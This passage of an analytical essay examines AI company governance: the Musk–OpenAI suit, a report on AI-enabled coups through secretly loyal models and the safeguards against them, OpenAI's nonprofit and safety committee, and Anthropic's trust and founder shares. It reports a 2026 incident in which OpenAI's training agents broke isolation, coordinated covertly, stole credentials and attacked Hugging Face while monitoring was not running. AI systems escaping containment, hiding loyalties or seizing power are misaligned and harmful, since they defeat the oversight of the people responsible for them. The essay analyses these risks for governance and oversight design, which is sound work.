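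Musk's lawyers argued that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the nonprofit's mission to enrich themselves (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict (Scripps News, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). The case ended without a ruling on whether Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust. Rejecting Musk in 2017 also left open who could check the remaining founders.

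### How AI could help someone seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, explain how control of an AI company might turn into control of a country. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and they can refuse to obey. AI that outperformed the best human experts could replace them. The report describes three ways in which this might help a small group to seize power:

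- Leaders could replace staff or soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone.
- Someone could build AI systems that appear to serve everyone but are secretly loyal to one person.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is very good at hacking, designing weapons or planning political strategy.

To estimate the size of such a workforce, the report uses a forecast that the largest AI company could perform about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a human-level system.

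Secret loyalty is the hardest of these dangers for outsiders to notice. It might develop like this:

1. AI systems take over most of the work of building new models, so few people watch the process.
2. The chief executive tells these systems to make the next model secretly loyal to him.
3. That model builds the same loyalty into its successors.
4. The armed forces test one of the successors, find nothing wrong and start using it.
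5. The model helps him take power when he gives the order.

When the report came out in April 2025, researchers had already trained models to hide their aims, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Davidson and colleagues consider the danger serious only for much more capable systems. They want the safeguards in place before such systems exist:

| Safeguard | What it would make harder | Who could remove it |
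|---|---|---|
| Rules telling models to obey the law and not to help create secret loyalties | Using AI staff who never object | The company |
| Outside audits of models, training data and code | Hiding a loyalty | The company, unless the law requires audits |
| Security that works even against senior executives | Changing a model secretly or using one without safeguards | The company's leaders, if others go along |
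| Contracts limiting how governments may use AI | Misuse by officials | Not the government alone |
| Buying military AI from several independent suppliers | Controlling the armed forces through one supplier | The government |
| Sharing powerful capabilities with several independent groups | Keeping exclusive access | The company, against the wishes of those who would lose access |

The audits would need much better access than most evaluators have now. In one experiment the report cites, teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. At OpenAI, Transluce sees only selected models, tests and records.

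An obvious objection is that a leader who wants to seize power will remove the safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues admit that many safeguards could be removed this way. They answer that some cannot be removed without another party's consent, and that most would-be plotters would probably act only if they had an easy chance. This seems plausible, but nobody can test it. Davidson and colleagues do not say how many leaders would want to seize power this way.

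The last safeguard also conflicts with efforts to keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals. A company that lets only a few trusted people use its best hacking model makes an attack by an outsider less likely, but gives those people an advantage over everyone else. For capabilities too dangerous to publish, Davidson and colleagues suggest a compromise in which many people inside the company, its auditors, and both the executive and legislative branches of government would have access.

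A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* warns that a misaligned AI system (one with aims its makers did not intend) could take power for itself during a coup, because the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and could not easily use other people to control them. If this is right, even a completely selfish leader has a reason not to attempt a coup.

### Staff who refuse

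At present, a chief executive who wants to misuse an AI company needs help from its engineers, who can refuse, resign or tell someone. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals made it public and caused a scandal.

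Staff sometimes use their power to support the person in charge. In 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in order to bring Altman back. Employees who own stock may also lose a lot of money if they damage the company.

Whistleblower laws reduce the personal risk of speaking up. California's SB 53 forbids AI developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law defines catastrophe mainly by deaths and damage. An executive who quietly gives himself sole access to a powerful model hasn't yet harmed anyone, so an employee who reports him might not have protection. Employees also have to believe the protection will work, and OpenAI's disputed dismissals in October have probably made that harder to believe.

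Automation weakens whistleblowing as a check, even if the law protects whistleblowers well, because fewer people need to know about a plot. If each person who knows has an independent 3% chance of exposing it, a plot that needs 100 engineers has a 95% chance of being exposed, while one that needs five has a 14% chance. If a plot needs only AI systems, stopping it depends on whether those systems refuse to help. Davidson and colleagues therefore want different human teams to control different stages of development even after AI can do all the work.

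### Models that refuse

AI developers publish rules for how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. OpenAI calls its rules a model spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells its model Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

A rule that an AI model must refuse to help executives abuse their power is a pre-commitment by the company. The model's role is like that of Ulysses' crew, who kept him tied to the mast when he ordered them to release him. If an executive asks the model to build a secret loyalty into an AI system, it should refuse, as an honest engineer would. Unlike an engineer, the model works around the clock and has no stock to lose, and every copy of it follows the same rule.

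An AI model is easier to deceive than an engineer. It may have little information about a request beyond what the user provides, and a plotter can divide a project into harmless-looking tasks. For example, finding a security flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that companies keep records of how staff use models and look for suspicious patterns across many sessions.

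The bigger weakness is that the company can retrain the model, or keep a version without the rule for internal use. Training the model to resist such changes would be dangerous, because the company must be able to correct a model that has learned the wrong aims or mistakes an ordinary request for a plot. A model that refuses to take part but still lets people shut it down or retrain it is much safer, although an executive with the power to retrain it could train it to stop refusing.

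The rule therefore protects the public only if the executive can't change the model alone and in secret. Davidson and colleagues suggest requiring several people to approve access to models that lack safeguards and to review the code used in training. They also suggest taking a digital fingerprint of each finished model and storing copies in different places. If an outside auditor held a copy, it could check whether the model in use was still the one it had tested.

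## OpenAI's controlling nonprofit

OpenAI's founders turned down Musk's bid for control in 2017, but they still needed investors' money and someone to keep the investors in check, so they gave the final say to the board of a nonprofit. In November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him five days later. California and Delaware negotiated a narrower form of nonprofit control in 2025, and an attack by OpenAI's own AI agents tested it within a year.

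### The original design

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with a mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise money for computing. The nonprofit's board controlled this arm, including its management, and the directors owed their duty to the mission, even if investors lost money as a result.

The design also capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors. Any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI had also promised to reserve AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft, its largest investor, had no rights to AGI (Not For Private Gain, *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025).

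The caps mattered only if OpenAI became enormously valuable. An investor whose stake has grown 20 times wants the next product released as much as an investor in any other company does. The caps determined who would own the wealth from AGI but did little to reduce the pressure to build it quickly, so restraint in ordinary decisions depended on the board.

The board had few staff of its own. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after the for-profit arm was created. The directors had complete authority over the company but relied on its staff and managers for nearly everything they knew about it.

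### Five days in November 2023

By the autumn of 2023, departures had shrunk the board to six people. Altman, board chair Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were policy researcher Helen Toner, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They said in a statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of this only shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day.

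Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing the directors to reverse the decision. On Sunday night the directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. By Monday most of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board made up of D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers.

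| | Legal power | Practical power |
|---|---|---|
| The directors | Could dismiss the chief executive and choose his successor and their own | Very little once the staff had sided with Altman |
| Microsoft | No seat on the board and no vote | Supplied the computing, had rights to the technology and could hire the staff |
| Employees | None over the board | Could leave together and continue their work at Microsoft |
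| Altman | None after his dismissal | The loyalty of most staff and investors |

On Tuesday the directors still had all the legal powers they had used on Friday, and no court had ordered them to back down. But if they had not backed down, they might have been left controlling a company with hardly any staff. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

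Toner reportedly told executives during the crisis that even the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. This was a defensible account of the directors' legal duty, which was to humanity and not the company, but it gave the 770 employees little reason to stay. If most of them had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued similar work with no nonprofit above them, so it is doubtful that humanity would have benefited.

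### What the directors did not explain

The directors gave no example of what Altman had concealed, even to the staff that weekend, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation they couldn't check. The directors expected people to accept their verdict because of who had reached it, which is what critics of self-certification object to when a company does it.

Toner gave her reasons in 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. Two executives had also described his behaviour to the directors and supplied evidence. She said the directors had acted in secret because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out.

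Sutskever later testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He conceded that much of the material came from the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and that he hadn't checked some of it with the people involved.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and was within the old board's discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or OpenAI's finances. It also criticised the old directors for acting hastily, without holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to reply. Altman rejoined the board that month.

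The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A board that can't trust what its chief executive tells it about safety procedures can't supervise safety, even if it has no concerns about any particular product. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and read thousands of documents, so its findings deserve some weight. But the board that commissioned the review was formed as a result of Altman's return, and OpenAI never published the full report.

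The directors had the power to dismiss Altman and used it lawfully, but they had not prepared the evidence that would have made the decision last. They also had few smaller steps available that did not depend on a chief executive they no longer trusted. The 2025 restructuring set out a power to stop a single release.

### A committee with Altman on it

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led safety research together, left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products". Later that month the board formed a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was one of its four members, so he would be helping to review decisions he had made as chief executive. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the departing researchers' criticism could draw scrutiny to his role.

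Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board and the committee in August. In September Altman and Taylor left the committee and Kolter became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. The committee also gained the power to delay a release.

### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the for-profit company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object because OpenAI was incorporated as a charity in Delaware and held its assets in California. After long negotiations, OpenAI settled for a plan that kept the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in charge of the for-profit arm, which became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC.

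| | 2019 to 2025 | OpenAI's proposal | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| What the nonprofit controls | The company's management | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's votes | The choice of directors, and approval of safety decisions |
| Does it govern AGI? | Yes | No | Only through those powers |
| Its financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly worth $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

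Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and a right to remove them. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell major assets or create other shares that can vote on directors.

On safety and security, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The committee stays with the Foundation and has "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety decisions. It can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same commitments.

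The mission-only rule excludes money as a reason but leaves many others. A manager who wants to release a risky model can argue that it will help cure diseases, or that OpenAI must stay ahead of careless rivals. Both are arguments about humanity's benefit, and a director could accept either in good faith. The rule also doesn't cover decisions such as lobbying, where Not For Private Gain says profit and mission may also conflict.

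The Foundation also has a financial reason to favour speed. It will receive additional shares if the PBC's share value grows at least tenfold within 15 years (about 17% a year). Directors are not allowed to consider this when deciding safety matters, because the Foundation is a shareholder. But they may find it hard to ignore that the money would pay for the Foundation's charitable work.

### Ways around the Foundation's control

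Shareholders can also remove the PBC's directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to vote for it. Share sales have probably reduced the Foundation's stake since then. Not For Private Gain estimates it at about 22%, in which case 86% of the other shares would be enough. The Foundation would also choose the replacements. Investors are therefore unlikely to remove directors, but doing so gets easier each time OpenAI sells new shares.

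The Foundation could more simply give up its Class N shares, a decision the memorandum leaves to its board. If the Foundation plans to consent to a change of control, or to weaken those shares, it must give California's Attorney General at least 21 days' notice. The Attorney General can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the plan, but he cannot veto it. To stop it, he would have to go to court within the notice period.

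The Foundation's board would decide whether to surrender control of the PBC, and nine of its 11 directors, including Altman, also sit on the PBC's board. The agreements require those nine to attend yearly training on their separate duties. That may help a director who is confused about which duty applies, but the Foundation's board would still be judging its own members' decisions at the company.

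Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six in September 2026, when the Foundation had ten directors:

- Altman has invested in companies that supply OpenAI or work with it.
- Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
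- David Vélez and Robin Vince run Nubank and the bank BNY, which both buy OpenAI's services.

Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported the appointment of Vélez and Vince in July. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review, says that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring.

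These ties don't show that anyone has put a customer's interests first, and a company this large does business with many of the firms that experienced directors come from. California required most of the PBC's directors to be independent, with no relationship that could compromise their judgment, but the board itself decides who meets that test.

### If the committee refused a release

Suppose the committee wanted to stop a model that management planned to release the following week. The published agreements suggest roughly this sequence:

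1. The committee finds out what the model can do. Kolter may attend the PBC's board meetings and must receive any safety information that its directors get. Beyond that, he depends on what managers report.
2. The committee withholds its approval or demands further safeguards.
3. Management objects. It can offer new evidence, or it can argue that the dispute isn't about safety and security, in which case the committee has no say. The contract that should settle this point is not public.
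4. Management asks the Foundation's full board to overrule the committee. The memorandum doesn't say whether the board may do so. But the committee's authority comes from a resolution of that board, which could probably amend it after notifying the Attorney General.
5. If the board supports the committee and management releases the model anyway, the Foundation can sue the PBC under the contract. It can also replace the PBC's directors with people who will dismiss the managers.
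6. If the board supports management, the committee has no obvious further step. The attorneys general could claim that the Foundation's directors had breached their duty to the mission, and California could ask a San Francisco court to enforce the memorandum.

The committee is strongest at the second step, because it can withhold approval without a lawsuit or a dismissal. Staff are also much less likely to resign over a delayed product than over a dismissed chief executive. The arrangement works if management respects the committee's refusal.

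The fourth step is the weakest, because most of the directors who would hear management's appeal also govern the company. If the board overruled the committee, the attorneys general might not learn of it in time. OpenAI must give notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but nothing in the memorandum requires it to report that the board overruled the committee about one model. Senior managers meet California's office only quarterly, unless it asks for more meetings. Requiring OpenAI to tell both states within a day whenever anyone overrules the committee would add almost no burden and solve much of this problem.

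### Two formal delays

Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" and that its requests for more information had delayed a model on many other occasions. He said nobody had resisted.

This is evidence that the committee has done more than approve whatever it is shown. Neither Kolter nor OpenAI has said which models it delayed, for how long or why, so it is hard to know how much more. Two delays in five reviews would suggest a more active committee than two in 50. Managers may not have resisted because they respect the committee, or because it asked only for delays that caused them little trouble.

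### The Hugging Face attack

The Safety and Security Committee faced a much harder test in the summer of 2026. In May, models that OpenAI was training found a way to get from their training environment onto the internet. On 12 May, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began leaving messages on an improvised board. A team at OpenAI noticed this but didn't understand what it meant.

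OpenAI happened to wipe the message board when it rebuilt the server the agents had crashed in early July, but the agents found another way to communicate within three days. Over a weekend that month, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face and carried out more than 17,000 actions. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole passwords and other credentials, and copied private software. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems.

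Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI took about a week to realise its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI has admitted that its software for monitoring agents' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research examined how the agents behaved, but the committee's part in the events is still unknown. No public record shows whether anyone told the committee about the message board, the crashed server or the decision to resume testing.

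The committee's powers are also poorly suited to this kind of failure. Its remit covers "model development and deployment", which should include internal tests, and it may require "mitigation measures". But the strongest measure named in the memorandum is halting a release, and nobody was releasing these models. A committee of part-time directors that examines each model shortly before launch will miss an attack during training.

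OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. This is a natural job for the committee, but it has to judge its own performance if it knew, or should have known, about the warning signs. Relaying a TechCrunch article, InternetUA's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026) reported in September that Kolter had made no public comment on the incidents and OpenAI had not replied to a question about his view of its safety practices.

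OpenAI's conduct after the attack was better. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* cites the company's September pause in training and testing as a costly safety decision, but does not mention the committee. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee demanded the pause, approved it or heard about it afterwards, which would be very different results for nonprofit control.

### Checking the 20 commitments

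In early September 2026 Not For Private Gain compared OpenAI's conduct with the 20 commitments it had made to the two states.

| Verdict | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation still appoints the PBC's directors |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Regular meetings with the attorneys general |
| Partly compliant or uncertain | 2 | Protection of teenagers, conflict-of-interest rules |
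| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule, support for the nonprofit, independent directors |
| Not yet due | 2 | A second separate director, the first annual report |

The eight "presumed" verdicts show how little outsiders can verify. The campaign could confirm only a quarter of OpenAI's promises as kept, mostly ones that anyone can check on a website or in a public filing.

Its doubts about the mission-only rule rest mainly on the Hugging Face attack. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the rule concerns directors' reasons rather than results. Managers who care only about the mission can still misjudge a danger, and directors who put profit first can avoid harm by luck. A record of what the directors knew and discussed would settle the matter, but none is public.

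The campaign has a stronger case about staff. It found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help the committee supervise the company, although it had hired people to give away money. OpenAI can't easily blame the agreement for this. The memorandum requires the PBC to provide the support the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and lets the Foundation's board decide what that is if the two organisations disagree. The directors could therefore ask for a full-time investigator with access to the company's records.

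Taylor's testimony in May suggests why they may not have asked. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant oversight. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the Foundation planned to invest at least $1 billion in 2026, compared with about $7.6 million in 2024. But the directors wouldn't learn from even large grants whether a monitor was running.

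OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the assessment, but it soon filled the empty seat. On 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He sits on the PBC's board only as a non-voting observer.

Christiano is an unusually demanding choice, and OpenAI probably wouldn't have picked him if it wanted a quiet committee. He helped develop a standard method of training language models while at OpenAI, left in 2021 and later tested models for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make this risk acceptable.

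Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies Delaware, which asked for two directors outside the PBC's board. California requires that one "current" director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board, which could mean that an existing director had to leave the PBC's. *OpenAI Report Card*, which is otherwise scathing, accepts that Christiano meets the requirement. Still, no director gave up a seat on the PBC's board. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman remain on the committee, members who also sit on that board outnumber the two who don't.

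Christiano wants the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". A good place to start would be the report on progress towards the mission that the PBC must publish at least once a year. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, and no such report seems to have appeared by early December 2026. OpenAI might argue that it has until the end of the calendar year, but on the most natural reading of the requirement, the report is late.

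### Who can enforce the mission

Musk's lawsuit could have settled whether a donor can hold OpenAI to its founding purpose. He had given the nonprofit tens of millions of dollars, and claimed that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that he sought about $150 billion.

The claims failed in May 2026 because he had sued too late. Following the instructions on the verdict form, the nine jurors stopped once they had decided this, so they never considered whether anyone had betrayed the mission. The case did reach trial, so it doesn't establish that a donor can never bring such a claim.

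Musk wants to appeal, but an appeal normally has to wait until the remaining claims, mostly about competition, are decided. He asked for a separate final judgment on the charity claims. By mid-October the judge had not granted one and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. The judge has sent the parties to mediation, so the case may end in a settlement without any ruling on the mission.

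A time limit on lawsuits is a particular problem for complaints about mission drift. A donor knows when the limit starts to run if a company abandons its purpose in one decision. But when the company moves away from its purpose gradually, the donor can't prove much early on and may miss the deadline by waiting for more evidence.

For now the mission depends on the two attorneys general. Delaware's represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". Both can act if the Foundation's directors neglect their duty, and since 2025 they have had written agreements containing specific promises they can enforce. California's Attorney General announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, and in November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about its safeguards. But both are elected officials with many other duties, as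 Pennsylvania's was in the Hershey case, and their successors may care less.

OpenAI's stock market listing could add other enforcers. Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* reports that the listing is now planned for 2027. Delaware sets a much lower threshold for shareholders' lawsuits over a PBC's purpose once the company is listed. At OpenAI's latest reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, the stake needed to sue would fall from $25 billion to $2 million. A university or charity worried about safety could afford that, but so could an investor who thinks the company is too cautious. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors could answer such an investor that their charter forbids them to consider shareholders' financial interests.

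## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and founder shares

OpenAI's nonprofit owns roughly a quarter of the company it controls, so it gains when the company grows, whereas Anthropic gave a similar role to five trustees with no financial stake. Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI in 2020, wrote an early version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into their investment documents in 2021. They turned it into the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. In 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, its seven founders gave themselves a separate form of control.

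### The 2023 design

Anthropic said in 2023 that being a public benefit corporation was not enough, because shareholders still elect such a company's directors and can dismiss or sue them. Customers and suppliers can negotiate protections with a company, but the public has no contract with it and so can't charge it for the risks it creates. Anthropic expected AI to create unusually large risks and benefits for the public, so it wanted some of its directors to answer to someone other than investors.

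The trust holds a special share, called Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. According to Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped design the trust, the number it could elect increased gradually from one out of five to two and then three. Each increase came after a set time or once Anthropic had raised a set amount of money, and the trust was to elect a majority within four years regardless. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that outside checks matter more as its effects on society grow.

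Class T stock also entitles the trust to advance notice of certain actions. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of most of the company's shares. Notice is weaker than a veto, but it gives the trustees time to press their elected directors to intervene.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask Anthropic for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' secrets or to avoid work that would cost far more than it was worth.

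These terms keep the trustees close to the people they supervise. The chief executive can comment on every candidate for trustee, though he can't choose one. A trustee who annoys her colleagues may lose her seat within a year. Morley and colleagues present the short terms as a form of accountability, because trustees must re-evaluate one another often.

Anthropic expected the trust to influence rare decisions with very large consequences, not to interfere in ordinary business. It said the trust could give managers reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to protect those models against attacks by states, before trying to be first to market.

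### The override

The 2023 design included what Anthropic called "failsafe" provisions, which allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* focuses on this clause. Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell how large the majority had to be or how hard it would be to assemble. AI Lab Watch argues that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. If a few big investors could have abolished the trust, it would have kept its power to elect directors only as long as they did not object to how it used that power.

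Anthropic defended the override on the grounds that the trust was an experiment, and that people rarely get something like this right on the first try. The trustees choose their own successors, so if they turned out to be incompetent or began to use the company for a cause of their own, nobody could correct the mistake without an override. Anthropic also made the majority required for an override grow as the trust gained power, because by then it would have more experience with the arrangement and the stakes would be higher.

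This is a good reason to have some override, but a poor one for keeping its terms secret. Keeping the threshold secret also weakened the trust, because employees and the public couldn't judge whether to rely on its promises. Giving investors the power to remove trustees protects against bad trustees, but it also exposes good ones to commercial pressure, since investors are the people most likely to want a safety decision reversed for money. It would have been safer to give that power to a court or an attorney general.

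### Five classes of shares

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. The first confidential draft of its prospectus had no special share for the founders, but a later draft added one, according to the comparison of drafts in Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that Anthropic was asking its existing shareholders to approve the change.

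The table follows the description in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the authorised directors | No |
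| F | A company owned by the founders, the Founder LLC | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust chooses most of the directors but has no vote on general matters such as shareholder proposals. The founders decide those matters and elect the remaining directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust and the founders can together fill the whole board. Investors gained a board seat of their own in 2023, which Anthropic said would represent their views "into the future", but the founders' votes now decide who sits in every seat that the trust doesn't fill.

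The founders control the single Class F share by majority vote, so four of the seven are enough. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each "continuing" founder has one vote. Each also owns between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares, which carry separate votes. Neither selling those shares nor issuing new stock to the public would reduce the 50.1%.

If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes are generally split in the same proportion as the Class A shareholders' votes. A tie is possible with six voters, but not with seven unless someone abstains.

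The Class F share has no expiry date and, as Lichtenberg reported, lapses only after the Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Since a majority of the continuing founders directs the share, the number of people needed falls as founders leave:

| Founders remaining | Needed to direct 50.1% of the votes |
|---|---|
| 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |

Two people could therefore end up with a lasting majority on general matters, regardless of how much they owned by then. Dividing control among seven founders offers the most protection now and less with each departure. Requiring four votes no matter how many founders remained would have prevented this.

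After the founders' Class F share lapses, Anthropic's directors will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so only about a third of the board will face election in any year, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run the company once the share lapses. In 2023 Anthropic planned for the trust's influence to grow along with the company's effects on society. The founders' share partly reverses that plan, because the trust will be strongest after the founders have gone, and nobody knows whether the most dangerous decisions will come before then.

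### Who can change the trust now

The designers' account describes three ways to change the trust or its rights:

1. The trustees and the shareholders agree.
2. The trustees and the board agree. This was possible only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, presumably because after that the trustees would be making a deal with directors they had chosen.
3. A supermajority of shareholders acts without the trustees.

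A March 2026 automated check by Longterm Wiki put the supermajority at 85% of the voting power since November 2025, a year after the trust's powers were fully in place. At that level, anyone with just over 15% of the votes could have protected the trust. But Anthropic amended its certificate of incorporation in September. In the new version, loops found no clause letting other shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such clause must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

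Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements as exhibits to its prospectus a few weeks later (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Two days after the filing, Mowshowitz wrote that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust.

The cover of the prospectus is consistent with this claim but doesn't confirm it. It says employees' Class E shares may vote "only on certain limited matters", but doesn't list them. Popular AI describes these matters as specified protections. Mowshowitz reads such documents carefully, but his remark is a summary and doesn't establish whether a simple majority of employees' votes would be enough, or whether the founders and employees could dissolve the trust or only change its powers. These points depend on the wording of the trust agreement, and this caveat also applies to the table.

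| Who wants to change the trust | Can they do it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The trustees alone | No, they need the shareholders' agreement | The designers' account |
| The trustees and the board | Not any more | The designers' account |
| The founders alone | Apparently not | Mowshowitz's summary |
| The founders and employees together | Apparently yes | Mowshowitz's summary |
| Outside investors alone | Apparently not | Their minority of the votes, if an override counts general votes |

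Outside investors can probably no longer force an override without the founders, whether or not the old threshold survived. If Anthropic still required 85% and counted general votes, the founders' 50.1% would leave everyone else with less than 50%. The founders would need another 34.9%, or about 70% of the Class A votes, to reach the threshold.

In 2023 the override protected investors from bad trustees. Because of the founders' role, it now seems to depend on the company's leaders and staff, whom the trust is supposed to check. This makes the trust safer from investors who want to drop the mission, but less useful against founders who abuse their power. It also removes much of investors' power to dismiss the guardians, which is what Fried and Reiter liked about Anthropic.

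If the founders need employees' votes, though, the employees can refuse. Many joined Anthropic because of its mission and might vote against a plan to quietly weaken the trust. They are a less reliable check when a popular chief executive fights with trustees the staff hardly know, as OpenAI's directors discovered in 2023. Managers also decide whom to hire and promote. Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor, so someone who leaves for a rival laboratory in protest also loses their vote.

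Some of the relevant documents may still be missing. loops noticed that the certificate referred to a voting agreement that the trust could enter, and suggested that this agreement might restrict which directors the trust could appoint. Rijo's list of exhibits includes a stockholders' agreement but nothing called a voting agreement. The trust also has no duty to publish its decisions, its requests for information or the notices it receives from the company.

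### The trustees want a new chief executive

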